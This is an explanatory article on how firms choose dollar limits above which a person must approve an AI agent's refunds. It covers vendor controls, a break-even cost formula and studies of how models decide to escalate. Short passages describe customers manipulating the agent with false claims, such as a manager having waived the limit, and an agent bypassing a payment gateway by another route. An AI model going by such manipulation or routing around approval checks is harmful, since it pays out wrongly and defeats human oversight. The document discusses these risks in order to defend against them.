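# Setting dollar thresholds for human approval of AI-issued refunds

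## How an approval threshold works in an AI refund system

An approval threshold, written T from here on, is the amount above which a person must approve or refuse an AI agent's refund. The agent is a customer-service program built on a large language model. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order and can instruct the firm's payment software to send money back. The agent issues refunds at or below T without human approval. A threshold can also cover concessions, which are things of value other than refunds, such as credits, discounts or free replacements.

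Shops have long used approval thresholds with human staff. A cashier refunds a $20 shirt but calls a manager about a $900 television. Software agents now do the cashier's part. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a customer-service platform called Amazon Connect. By November 2025, its agents could process refunds with no person involved, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025). On November 30, 2026, AWS announced a feature called Resolutions. According to Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It turns to a person only if the transaction exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or the case needs human judgment.

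The company has to choose the limit, T. If T is too high, wrong refunds go out without human review. A wrong refund is one the company would not have paid had it known the facts, whether the cause was fraud, a mistake by the agent or a customer who manipulated the agent. If T is too low, staff spend their time approving small refunds while customers wait for their money.

### From the message to the payment

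Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for $140 back, and the firm has set the approval threshold, T, at $50. The agent finds the order, checks the return window and the refund policy, and concludes that the firm owes the money. At this stage it produces only a request to a payment tool, with an order number and an amount.

A rule outside the language model then compares the amount with T. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against letting a model that has read untrusted text decide how risky a request is, since hostile content could steer it toward "low-risk". A customer's message saying that a manager has already waived the limit might persuade the model, but it would not affect the rule's comparison.

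AWS sells a rule layer of this kind, which became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits at a gateway between the agent and its tools and evaluates each request before the tool runs. The AWS security blog calls this a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but it covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so an agent with a second route to the payment processor would bypass it. The rule also doesn't verify whether the lamp is really cracked. It limits how much the agent can pay on a false claim without human review, but the agent can still pay a false $40 claim.

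At $140, the lamp refund joins a queue, where a person called the approver accepts or refuses it. The approver needs to see more than the amount. AWS says a common mistake is to show approvers only the proposed action, which turns the review into a formality. It recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences where the approver can open them. If the approver accepts the refund, the software sends the money.

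DBOS's *Reliable Customer Service Agent* shows the whole sequence in working code. DBOS makes software that lets long-running programs survive crashes, and its sample agent refunds an order immediately unless the price is over 1,000 (the code names no currency). Above that price, the program marks the order as pending, emails an administrator links to approve or reject the refund, and waits up to a week. Meanwhile, the agent tells the customer that the request needs manual review, and the customer can keep chatting about other things or leave and come back days later.

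One line of that code rejects the refund on any result other than an approval, including a week of silence. A customer with a valid claim can therefore lose it because nobody opened an email. AWS also treats blocking as the usual fallback when no reviewer responds, but it tells firms to add an escalation path, such as notifying a second reviewer.

### Approving a payment and escalating a conversation

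In the lamp case, a person makes one decision about one payment while the agent keeps talking to the customer. In an escalation, by contrast, a person takes over the whole conversation, including any explanations and apologies. Pasquale DeMaio, vice president of Amazon Connect, told Customer Experience Dive that on Amazon's product, the customer can ask for this handoff or the AI agent can start it itself.

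Approving a refund and handing the customer to a person need separate triggers, because a calm customer who is owed $800 may need only an approver's click, while a furious one who is owed $15 may need to talk to someone. Vendors often combine the two. In *How to automate refunds with AI without giving money away*, Kira, who builds refund agents at the software company eesel, proposes three lanes: the agent pays the clear cases, drafts a reply for a person to send in borderline ones, and routes the rest to staff. The last lane includes high-value orders, which are the only category based on amount, as well as requests outside the return window, suspected serial refunders and anyone who is clearly upset.

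The published descriptions of Amazon's new feature don't make clear whether a person only approves a refund over the limit or takes over the conversation. Wheatley uses the word "escalate" for these refunds, but also reports that the agent stays with the customer from start to finish. In the release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Amazon Connect Updates & Release Notes*, specialists step in "for approvals and exceptions", which sounds closer to approving a payment. Escalation adds more to the wage bill because staff have to handle the rest of the conversation instead of making a single decision.

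### Stripe's approval rules

In *Set up two-party approvals*, the payment processor Stripe explains how an administrator chooses an action, such as creating a refund, and sets the conditions under which it needs approval. An amount condition sets the dollar threshold. An actor condition limits the rule to certain team members or to agent-tagged API keys, the credentials a firm gives an AI agent so that Stripe can tell its requests from a person's. A rate condition applies when the number of requests in a set period exceeds a limit, so it can catch a burst of forty $45 refunds that a $50 amount condition would let through. The administrator can join conditions with "and" or "or".

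The administrator also chooses what happens when the conditions match. "Require approval" pauses the refund until a reviewer decides, while "Block" rejects it without review. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so the same account apparently cannot hold refunds above $50 for approval and also block those above $2,000.

When the agent tries to refund the lamp, Stripe returns an error marked `approval_required` and automatically files an approval request. The firm's developers have to handle that error, or the agent may tell the customer that the refund has failed or, worse, that it has gone through. Their code can attach a reason for the reviewer to read. Reviewers get an email if the administrator has named them individually. If the rule instead assigns everyone with the support specialist role, no email goes out, so someone has to remember to check the dashboard.

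Approval completes the refund automatically, and denial leaves the account unchanged. A request that nobody approves within 14 days expires. Stripe sends the firm's software a separate signal for each outcome, including one for an approved refund that fails to execute.

No one can approve their own request. Stripe counts an agent's key as an independent actor, so even in a business with a single user, the owner can review what the agent proposes.

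Stripe also maintains a default rule that holds refunds made with agent-tagged keys. The documentation gives no amount for this rule, so T is in effect zero until an administrator adds an amount condition or deletes the rule. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, so zero is a cautious starting point but a poor permanent setting. The rule covers only tagged keys, so it does not protect a firm that gives its agent an untagged one. Separately, Stripe advises firms to give agents restricted keys, which carry only the permissions the firm assigns, so that an agent meant to issue refunds cannot also send payouts.

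### What the amount measures

A $50 approval threshold can apply to several different sums. Suppose a customer returns a $30 cable from a $240 order, having received a $45 refund the month before. If the threshold applies to the individual refund, the system pays immediately. If it applies to the order total, the system holds the request for approval. The system also holds the request if the threshold applies to the customer's total refunds over two months, which would be $75.

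Stripe's amount condition tests the amount of the refund, while the DBOS sample code tests the price of the order. The two amounts are the same in the sample because it refunds only whole orders. If a firm that grants many partial refunds copied the DBOS test, its approval queue would grow because small refunds on expensive orders would also need approval.

Running totals are harder to build. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's rule layer, evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones, so two $40 refunds to the same customer would each pass a $50 limit. A newer language, Dogwood, extends Cedar with conditions that can count or add up an agent's earlier actions, but according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these conditions cover only a single session and can look back at most 24 hours. Such a rule can stop an agent from paying one customer ten times in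 an afternoon's conversation, but it would miss a customer who comes back every week. To catch that customer, the firm has to keep the total in its own records and supply it to the rule. It has some reason to do so, since people who learn the value of T can split a claim to stay under it.

Dogwood can also turn a flat limit into an approval threshold. One of AWS's sample rules permits a share sale only if someone approved that stock and number of shares within the past hour. A firm could write a similar rule for refunds above T.

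### The figures in circulation

Published examples mostly fall between $50 and $500. Kira's sample policy sends anything over $200 to a person and suggests starting with refunds under $50, with a person approving each reply at first. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to $500, and one in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* allows those under $200. Chargeflow can automatically refund a disputed card purchase before it becomes a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment. Chen's *Setting a Limit for Automated Alerts Refunds* uses $500 as an example limit for these automatic refunds. For one type of alert, merchants choose from 17 preset amounts between $20 and $2,000.

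| Source | Figure | What it measures | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | $200 | Not specified | A person decides |
| Classmethod | $200 | Refund | The rule denies the request |
| AWS | $500 | Refund | The rule denies the request |
| Chen | $500 | Original transaction | No automatic refund; the merchant can handle it as a chargeback |
| DBOS | 1,000 (no currency) | Order price | An administrator decides |

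Only two of the five limits send the payment to an approver, so the other three are not approval thresholds. None of the five comes with an explanation of how the amount was calculated. AWS uses $500 to demonstrate syntax, and its rule permits only refunds below $500, although its text allows refunds of "$500 or less". Chen's general reason for having a ceiling is to refund small transactions and save large ones for a dispute, but Chen gives no calculation for any amount on the menu.

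Kira comes closest to offering a method for setting a threshold. It advises running the agent on a few thousand closed refund tickets before launch and counting how many it would have approved and where it would have been wrong. This is a sensible test, but the post does not give an error rate that would justify $200 over $100 or $400. These limits come from vendors' examples and sample code, several of them from companies that sell refund automation, and no merchant has reported using any of them for its own customers.

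### An invented firm

A threshold such as $200 means little unless you know how large the firm's refunds are. The worked examples from here on use the invented firm that sold the lamp, and all its figures are illustrative. With no approval step, its agent would grant 10,000 refunds a month, worth $595,500 in total. The last two columns show the share of requests, and of refund dollars, that would wait for an approver if the firm set T at the bottom of each band. A refund of exactly $50 counts in the lower band.

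| Refund size | Refunds a month | Average | Total | Requests waiting | Dollars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25 | 4,500 | $15 | $67,500 | 100% | 100% |
| $25 to $50 | 2,500 | $36 | $90,000 | 55% | 89% |
| $50 to $100 | 1,600 | $70 | $112,000 | 30% | 74% |
| $100 to $200 | 900 | $140 | $126,000 | 14% | 55% |
| $200 to $500 | 400 | $300 | $120,000 | 5% | 34% |
| Above $500 | 100 | $800 | $80,000 | 1% | 13% |

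With T at $50, approvers see 3,000 requests a month, about 100 a day. With T at $200, they see 500, or roughly 17 a day, and the AI issues the lamp refund without human review. The queue shrinks quickly because most refunds are small, with seven in ten at $50 or less. But the 5% of requests above $200 account for a third of the dollars, so even a short queue lets approvers review much of the firm's refund spending.

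Each month, 2,500 refunds fall between those two settings. They total $238,000 and average $95. Whether a person should review them depends on the break-even amount. This is the refund size at which the loss a check is expected to prevent equals the combined cost of the check and the customer's wait.

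## The break-even amount for a single refund

The firm can pay the $140 lamp refund at once or hold it for an approver. Paying at once requires no labor, but the refund may be wrong, with a probability equal to the wrong-refund rate, p. The firm may recover part of a wrong refund, for instance by getting the goods back, so the loss share, v, is the fraction it does not recover. The expected loss from paying a refund of amount A at once is therefore p × v × A.

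Holding the refund costs c, the approver's labor for one decision, plus d, the expected cost of making the customer wait. Some loss also remains, because approvers miss things. If they refuse a share s of the wrong refunds they see (the catch rate), the expected loss that gets past them is p × (1 − s) × v × A. Holding is the cheaper choice when

c + d + p × (1 − s) × v × A < p × v × A

Subtracting the missed losses from both sides leaves

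c + d < p × s × v × A

The left side is the cost of a check and the right side is the loss it prevents on average. Dividing by p × s × v gives the break-even amount:

break-even amount = (c + d) / (p × s × v)

The rule produces a single dollar figure because the prevented loss grows with the refund while the cost of checking stays flat.

Suppose that for the invented firm, c is $3, d is $2, p is 4%, s is 50% and v is 1, meaning that the firm recovers nothing. A check then costs $5 and prevents two cents of expected loss per dollar of refund, so the break-even amount is $250. Checking the lamp refund would prevent $2.80 of expected loss, which is less than the check costs, while checking an $800 refund would prevent $16.

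Reviewing the 2,500 monthly refunds between $50 and $200 would cost $12,500 and prevent about $4,760 in losses, so the agent should pay them without asking. The firm can round the $250 break-even amount up or down without much harm, because checking a $200 refund wastes only $1, and so does failing to check a $300 one.

### How far the answer moves

A manager who counts only the approver's $3 and assumes that approvers catch every wrong refund would calculate a break-even amount of $3 / 4%, or $75. Including the $2 delay cost raises it to $125, and accounting for the half of wrong refunds that approvers miss doubles it to $250. A firm that used the $75 figure would hold a $100 refund expecting to gain $1, but would lose $3.

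| Change to the base case | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $250 |
| p falls to 2% | $500 |
| p rises to 10% | $100 |
| s falls to 25% | $500 |
| s rises to 80% | $156 |
| v falls to 60% | $417 |
| d falls to zero | $150 |
| d rises to $7 | $500 |
| Labor alone, perfect approver | $75 |

The wrong-refund rate, p, deserves the most attention because a firm can easily misjudge it by a factor of two or more. The break-even amount is $500 when p is 2% and $100 when p is 10%, and most of the limits in vendors' examples fall within that range. A firm can't tell whether any of those limits is right for it until it has measured p, s and v from its own refunds.

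We can also use the formula to find the error rate that would justify a proposed threshold. With the other figures unchanged, a threshold of $200 makes sense if 5% of refunds are wrong, and a threshold of $50 makes sense only if 20% are. If a manager proposes $50, colleagues can ask whether one refund in five is really a mistake.

The formula simplifies by treating c and d as fixed, although both rise when the queue gets busy. It also applies the same p to refunds of every size. If fraudsters ask for larger sums, p is higher for large refunds than for small ones, and the firm should use the rate for refunds near the proposed threshold instead of the overall average.

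### When approvers refuse valid refunds

Approvers also make the opposite mistake and refuse refunds that the firm owes. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* describes the same problem in card payments, where blocking a legitimate transaction inconveniences the customer, wastes investigators' time and hurts the company's reputation. It adds that such costs are hard to estimate.

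Suppose the firm's approvers refuse 1% of valid refunds and each refusal costs $50 in complaints, repeat work and lost business. Since 96% of the refunds in the queue are valid, these refusals add an average of 96% × 1% × $50, or $0.48, per check. That raises the cost of a check from $5 to $5.48 and the break-even amount to $274. If approvers refused 5% of valid refunds, the break-even amount would be $370.

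Telling approvers to be stricter can mean that fewer refunds are worth sending to them. If strictness raises the catch rate from 50% to 60% but also raises false refusals from 1% to 4%, the break-even amount rises to about $288.

### The reject option and cost-sensitive classification

The idea of accepting some loss to avoid a risky decision comes from work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how a machine should handle characters distorted by bad printing or electrical noise. The machine could either name a character or reject it, leaving it undecided. Chow looked for the rule that minimized expected loss, given a weight for each consequence. He also considered minimizing errors at a fixed rejection rate, which resembles the problem of a firm whose approvers can handle a limited number of refunds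 a day.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule that a machine should reject a case, meaning decline to decide it, whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives it as 1 minus the cost of rejection when a right answer costs nothing and an error costs 1. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should decide only when it is more than 80% sure.

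Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the rejection rate. The slope of that tradeoff equals the rejection threshold, so each further cut in errors takes more rejections than the last, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. Checking refunds has the same diminishing returns. The invented firm's first checks, on $800 refunds, prevent $16 in losses each. Once T falls to $250, one more check prevents only $5 in losses, which is what the check costs.

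Chow's setting treats every misread character as an equally serious error, but wrong refunds differ in size. Chan and Stolfo, in *Learning with Non-uniform Class and Cost Distributions*, accounted for differences in size when detecting credit card fraud, using half a million transactions from Chase Manhattan Bank. After consulting a bank representative, they gave every investigation a fixed overhead and treated any payment smaller than the overhead as not worth checking, however suspicious it looked, because the investigation would cost more than the possible loss.

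That floor is the break-even formula with p, s and v all set to 1. Under it, the invented firm would check every refund above $5. The firm's break-even amount is 50 times that because only 4% of its refunds are wrong and approvers catch only half of those. Chan and Stolfo applied the floor to payments that a fraud detector had already flagged, so a low threshold was more reasonable there. In their September 1996 test data, the detectors generally saved at least $300,000 in the month with overheads of $50 to $100. Chan and Stolfo warned that a large enough overhead would make fraud detection uneconomic.

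Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general rule of estimating the probability of each possible truth and then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. One of his examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. On these figures, if the chance of fraud is 4%, the bank should refuse a payment above about $885 even though it is 96% likely to be legitimate.

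Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. He found this mistake in a widely used set of German loan data, whose cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A refund team can make a similar mistake by counting the same refund as a gain if a check stops it and as a loss if it is paid immediately. This counts one saving twice and lowers the break-even amount from $250 to $125.

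### Turning confidence into a dollar threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, brought this reasoning to language-model agents. They use "escalate" for any handoff of a decision to a person, which includes asking someone to approve a payment. In their model, a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs the firm an error cost, and escalating costs a person's labor. If the agent has probability P of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × error cost. The agent should therefore escalate when

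P < 1 − labor cost / error cost

They prove that this threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost, provided that the agent's estimate of P is accurate.

If the firm recovers nothing, a wrong refund costs it the full amount, A. The invented firm's agent is right 96% of the time and a review takes $3 of labor, so the agent should escalate when 0.96 < 1 − 3/A, or when A is above $75. This matches the manager's earlier figure and rests on the same two assumptions: the theorem treats the person's answer as correct by definition, and it counts no cost for waiting.

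*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer, though its reviewer is a stronger AI model. The agent should escalate to the reviewer when its chance of being right is below q minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error, where q is the reviewer's chance of being right. If the reviewer is right no more than 96% of the time, the invented firm's agent should never escalate, however large the refund.

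### What eight models did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested whether models escalate at sensible points. They gave eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. As a side check, six of the models were also tested on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, and they escalated at least 68% of the time.

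Cases usually came with a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, such as 91% for loan applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

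The table also shows the refund size at which each threshold would be optimal under their theorem, if a review costs $3.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Refund size it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $16 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $20 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
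| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same company but have thresholds 38 points apart.

The dollar column shows what a firm gets by default if it installs one of these models and lets it decide. Nobody had told the models what an error cost in these runs, so they could not have adjusted for it. For the $140 lamp, the theorem requires 98% confidence, and six of the eight models would act on much less.

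The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When the researchers left out the accuracy sentence, they inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. That estimate was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against a true 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

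Errors of that size would badly distort a refund threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of a systematic bias, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when its probabilities are wrong. In the invented firm's base case, an agent that is right 96% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 98% would ask for approval above $500 instead of $250, and one that estimates its accuracy at 100% would never ask.

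### Cost framing, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers tried to correct the thresholds by telling two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. They scored how often each model made the cheaper choice, with and without extra reasoning before answering.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
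|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the cost or having it reason barely changed its score, but doing both raised it by nearly 17 points. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although the problem can be solved with one line of arithmetic.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then scored 100% in nearly every test, including the film choices, which they had kept out of training. The one reported error came when acting and escalating cost exactly the same.

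Removing the accuracy sentence lowered the score to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the decision depends heavily on that figure, it got only 48% to 68% right.

### Should the model or a written rule decide?

The case for the model is that a dollar limit ignores how likely a refund is to be wrong. Take two $240 refunds, one for a parcel the warehouse has scanned back in and one for a parcel the customer says never came. If the first has a 1% chance of being wrong and the second a 20% chance, a check prevents $1.20 of loss on the first and $24 on the second. With a flat $250 threshold, the AI pays both without a check. Models respond to such differences to some degree. All eight models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. *Causal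 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that stated confidence predicted when each of four models declined to answer.

But a model that responds to uncertainty may still fail to apply the firm's costs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn one point for a right answer, lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and score zero for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered nearly everything, including GPT-5-mini, which had responded to stated costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test. One likely reason is that the earlier test gave it an accuracy figure, while here it had to estimate its own.

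Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found something similar in small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should then have increased abstentions further, but they fell by less than a percentage point. Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds, but when it was asked to reply in a few words, it went from answering 1% of questions to at least 93%. An edit to a refund agent's tone instructions could undo its caution in the same way.

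The best evidence for letting a model decide comes from fine-tuning on worked arithmetic, but it has gaps. The highest cost ratio in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's training was 50, which corresponds to a $150 refund at $3 a review, while an $800 refund has a ratio of 267. None of their eight models talked with a customer who stood to gain from a mistake, and none is a leading model as of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the trained model succeeded only when someone gave it the accuracy, and a firm that knows that number can put it into the formula without training a model.

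Practitioners also raise concerns about control. The team behind Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, first let a language model decide when to escalate. The team reported that this worked well but was slow and gave them limited control over decision thresholds. freeCodeCamp's *How to build an AI support agent* recommends moving the decision out of the model entirely, partly because the model's behavior can change when the provider updates it. Models from the same family differ enough to make that concern credible. A firm that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would change which refunds go to a human, even if its written policy stayed the same.

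The written rule should therefore require human approval for every refund above T, and the agent should not be able to bypass it to issue a $600 refund, however confident the model is. Below T, the model's uncertainty can still be useful, since the agent might ask for approval of a $60 refund that looks odd.

A written rule can still fail if it relies on the model's own confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models lost less on a very hard exam at high penalties, but still did worse than if they had never answered. Moon first corrected a model's self-assessments using questions with known answers. This worked when the questions came from the same set, but when Moon applied corrections from one trivia set to another, the model did worse at a 75% threshold than if it had never answered. A firm that takes its p from a vendor's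 test or another company's refunds runs the same risk.

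## Expected losses from wrong refunds

A firm can estimate the wrong-refund rate, p, by measuring customer fraud, policy errors by the agent and manipulation of the agent separately, then adding the three rates. Warehouse staff find fraud when they open returned parcels. The firm can find policy errors by replaying old requests, and it finds manipulation mostly by having employees try it themselves. In the invented firm, the 4% might consist of 2.5% customer fraud, 1% policy errors and 0.5% manipulation.

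### Industry figures for returns fraud

A firm with no records of its own might start from the 9% fraud rate in the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The federation is the US retailers' trade body, and Happy Returns, a UPS company, handles returns for online shops. They surveyed 358 e-commerce professionals at merchants with at least $500 million in revenue and asked roughly what percentage of their returns were fraudulent. The 9% is an average of these estimates, and only from merchants that track fraudulent returns. It excludes wardrobing (wearing an item once and returning it) and bracketing (ordering several sizes to keep one).

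Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026) puts fraud much lower, at 2% of returns, or $14 billion of the $706 billion in goods that customers returned in 2025. Another 12% was abuse, which Appriss defines as "excessive but legitimate returns". Appriss sells software that screens returns, and it drew on its clients' transactions and a survey of shoppers.

Fraud and abuse are easy to confuse. In December 2024, an Appriss Retail press release headline put the year's cost to retailers of "fraudulent returns and claims" at $103 billion. The company's 2024 report attributes the same $103 billion, about 15% of returns, to fraud and abuse together. A manager who compared the 2024 headline with the 2% figure for 2025 would conclude that fraud had almost disappeared.

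Other surveys use different measures. Merchant Risk Council, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), based on 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries, reports fraud on 3.5% of orders. Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026) covers an analysis by ReBound, a returns company, which found £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns. That is £29 per returned order, but converting it to a rate requires the average order value.

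The last column below shows the invented firm's break-even amount if it used each rate as p and kept its other figures the same.

| Source | Rate | What it counts | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appriss Retail | 2% | Fraud, as a share of returned dollars | $500 |
| Merchant Risk Council | 3.5% | Fraud, as a share of orders | $286 |
| National Retail Federation | 9% | Fraud, as a share of returns | $111 |
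| Appriss Retail | 14.2% | Fraud and abuse, as a share of returned dollars | $70 |

The highest rate is the least suitable for estimating losses from wrong refunds because it includes abuse, such as customers ordering two sizes and returning one. If the policy allows this, the refund is correct.

### Why an industry rate is not p

An industry rate covers all returns, while p covers only the requests that the agent would grant. Suppose the invented firm receives 11,000 requests a month and 9% of them, or 990, are fraudulent. The agent refuses 1,000 requests because the order is too old, the item is excluded or the carrier's records contradict the customer. If 740 of the refused requests are fraudulent, the other 250 fraudulent requests are among the 10,000 that the agent grants. Fraud then adds 2.5 percentage points to p instead of 9.

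An industry rate can also be too low. Appriss Retail found that customers make 81% of returns in a store, where a clerk can open the box. A chat agent often has only the customer's account to go on, and retailers often pay before anyone inspects the item, according to Fox News. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 52% of fraud professionals reported false claims that goods never arrived, the most common type of refund abuse. Such a claim can pass every check the agent has. A firm whose agent mainly handles missing and damaged parcels might well have a p above 9%.

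In a National Retail Federation and Happy Returns survey of 2,006 people who had returned an online purchase, 18% admitted returning an empty box in the past year. The survey didn't measure the share of returns that were empty boxes, which is probably much lower because these shoppers made several returns each.

The hypothetical firm can better estimate its losses from wrong refunds by investigating a sample of its own refunds. For returns, it can check what the customer sent back. For missing parcels, it can look at the carrier's delivery photo or location data. Damage claims are harder to check because the customer often keeps the item and a photo is the only evidence.

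### Damage photos made with AI

Photos submitted with refund claims are now easy to fake. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man who used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He claimed refunds without returning the fruit, then resold it. He did this on more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan in total, before a court in Hunan convicted him of fraud. The orders averaged about 160 yuan, a little over $20, so almost any approval threshold would have let the claims through.

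Having a person check the photo doesn't always prevent a wrong refund. Xiao also interviewed a clothing seller who had agreed to refund a customer who cut up the garment. The customer's photo showed a suspiciously neat cut, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. The customer withdrew the claim after the seller pointed out these flaws, but refiled it the next day. The platform paid over the seller's objection. A lawyer told Xiao that platforms often compress uploaded images, which can remove original file data that might expose a fake.

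British restaurants have also reported customers using AI-generated images to get refunds and free meals (Clark, 2026, *AI Food Fraud*). In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 30% of respondents who saw customer misuse rising blamed newer fraud tools, a category that includes AI used to misrepresent delivered items. These accounts show that fake photos work, but not what share of damage claims use them. A firm that measured p on damage claims from 2024 should measure it again.

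### How often agents misapply refund policy

Researchers measure policy errors with simulated customers. One widely used test, tau-bench, comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The test's retail part has 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges, cancellations and address changes, in a made-up shop with 1,000 orders (*CAST*, 2026). The agent must follow a written policy while talking to the customer and updating the shop's records. The highest score in AnotherWrapper's list of published results, *tau-bench Retail* (2026), was 91.9% as of August 20, 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

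Adding the missing 8.1% to p would be a mistake, because an agent also fails a task if it refuses a valid refund or saves the wrong address, and neither failure pays out money. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in tau2-bench, the successor test, some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to make the right change. A firm would need to know how often the agent paid when it should not have, and a single score doesn't separate those failures from the rest.

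The score can also miss errors. *CXBench* (2026) notes that an agent can reach the correct result and still break policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Some answer keys are also wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks in tau-bench's airline part. The others had faults such as answer keys that included flight cancellations the policy forbade.

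With only 115 tasks, chance could also noticeably affect the measured failure rate. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of retail requests, a measured rate of 8.1% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

Results also depend heavily on how hard the policy is to find and read. Sierra's newer test gives the agent 698 documents on the products of a fictional financial company. According to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of these tasks on a single attempt in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% by May. Sierra says they are "far from solved". Newer models may do better, but two shops using the same model should expect different error rates if one has a one-page refund policy and the other has exceptions scattered over hundreds of help articles.

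*LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of a policy error from tau2-bench. A simulated customer wanted to return a tablet and have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's account. The agent agreed to use the Mastercard, but a rule outside the model blocked the payment. An approver who checked only whether the tablet was returnable might have approved the refund.

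The firm can measure such errors by replaying its own closed requests, including ones its policy forbids. If the agent grants 1,800 of 2,000 requests and 18 of those refunds break policy, policy errors add 1 percentage point to p. The firm should run each request several times, because a single replay will expose an agent that always misreads the gift-card rule but will probably miss one that misreads it one time in twenty. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

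Manipulation needs its own test because most simulated customers are honest. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, left out adversarial attacks. Employees can pose as customers who invent a manager's promise or keep pleading after a refusal, and the firm can measure the share of attempts that get a refund. The firm also has to estimate how often real customers try this. If attempts make up 5% of requests and succeed 10% of the time, manipulation adds about half a percentage point to p.

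### What a wrong refund finally costs

For a false claim about the lamp, the loss share, v, is 1, because the customer keeps both the lamp and the $140.

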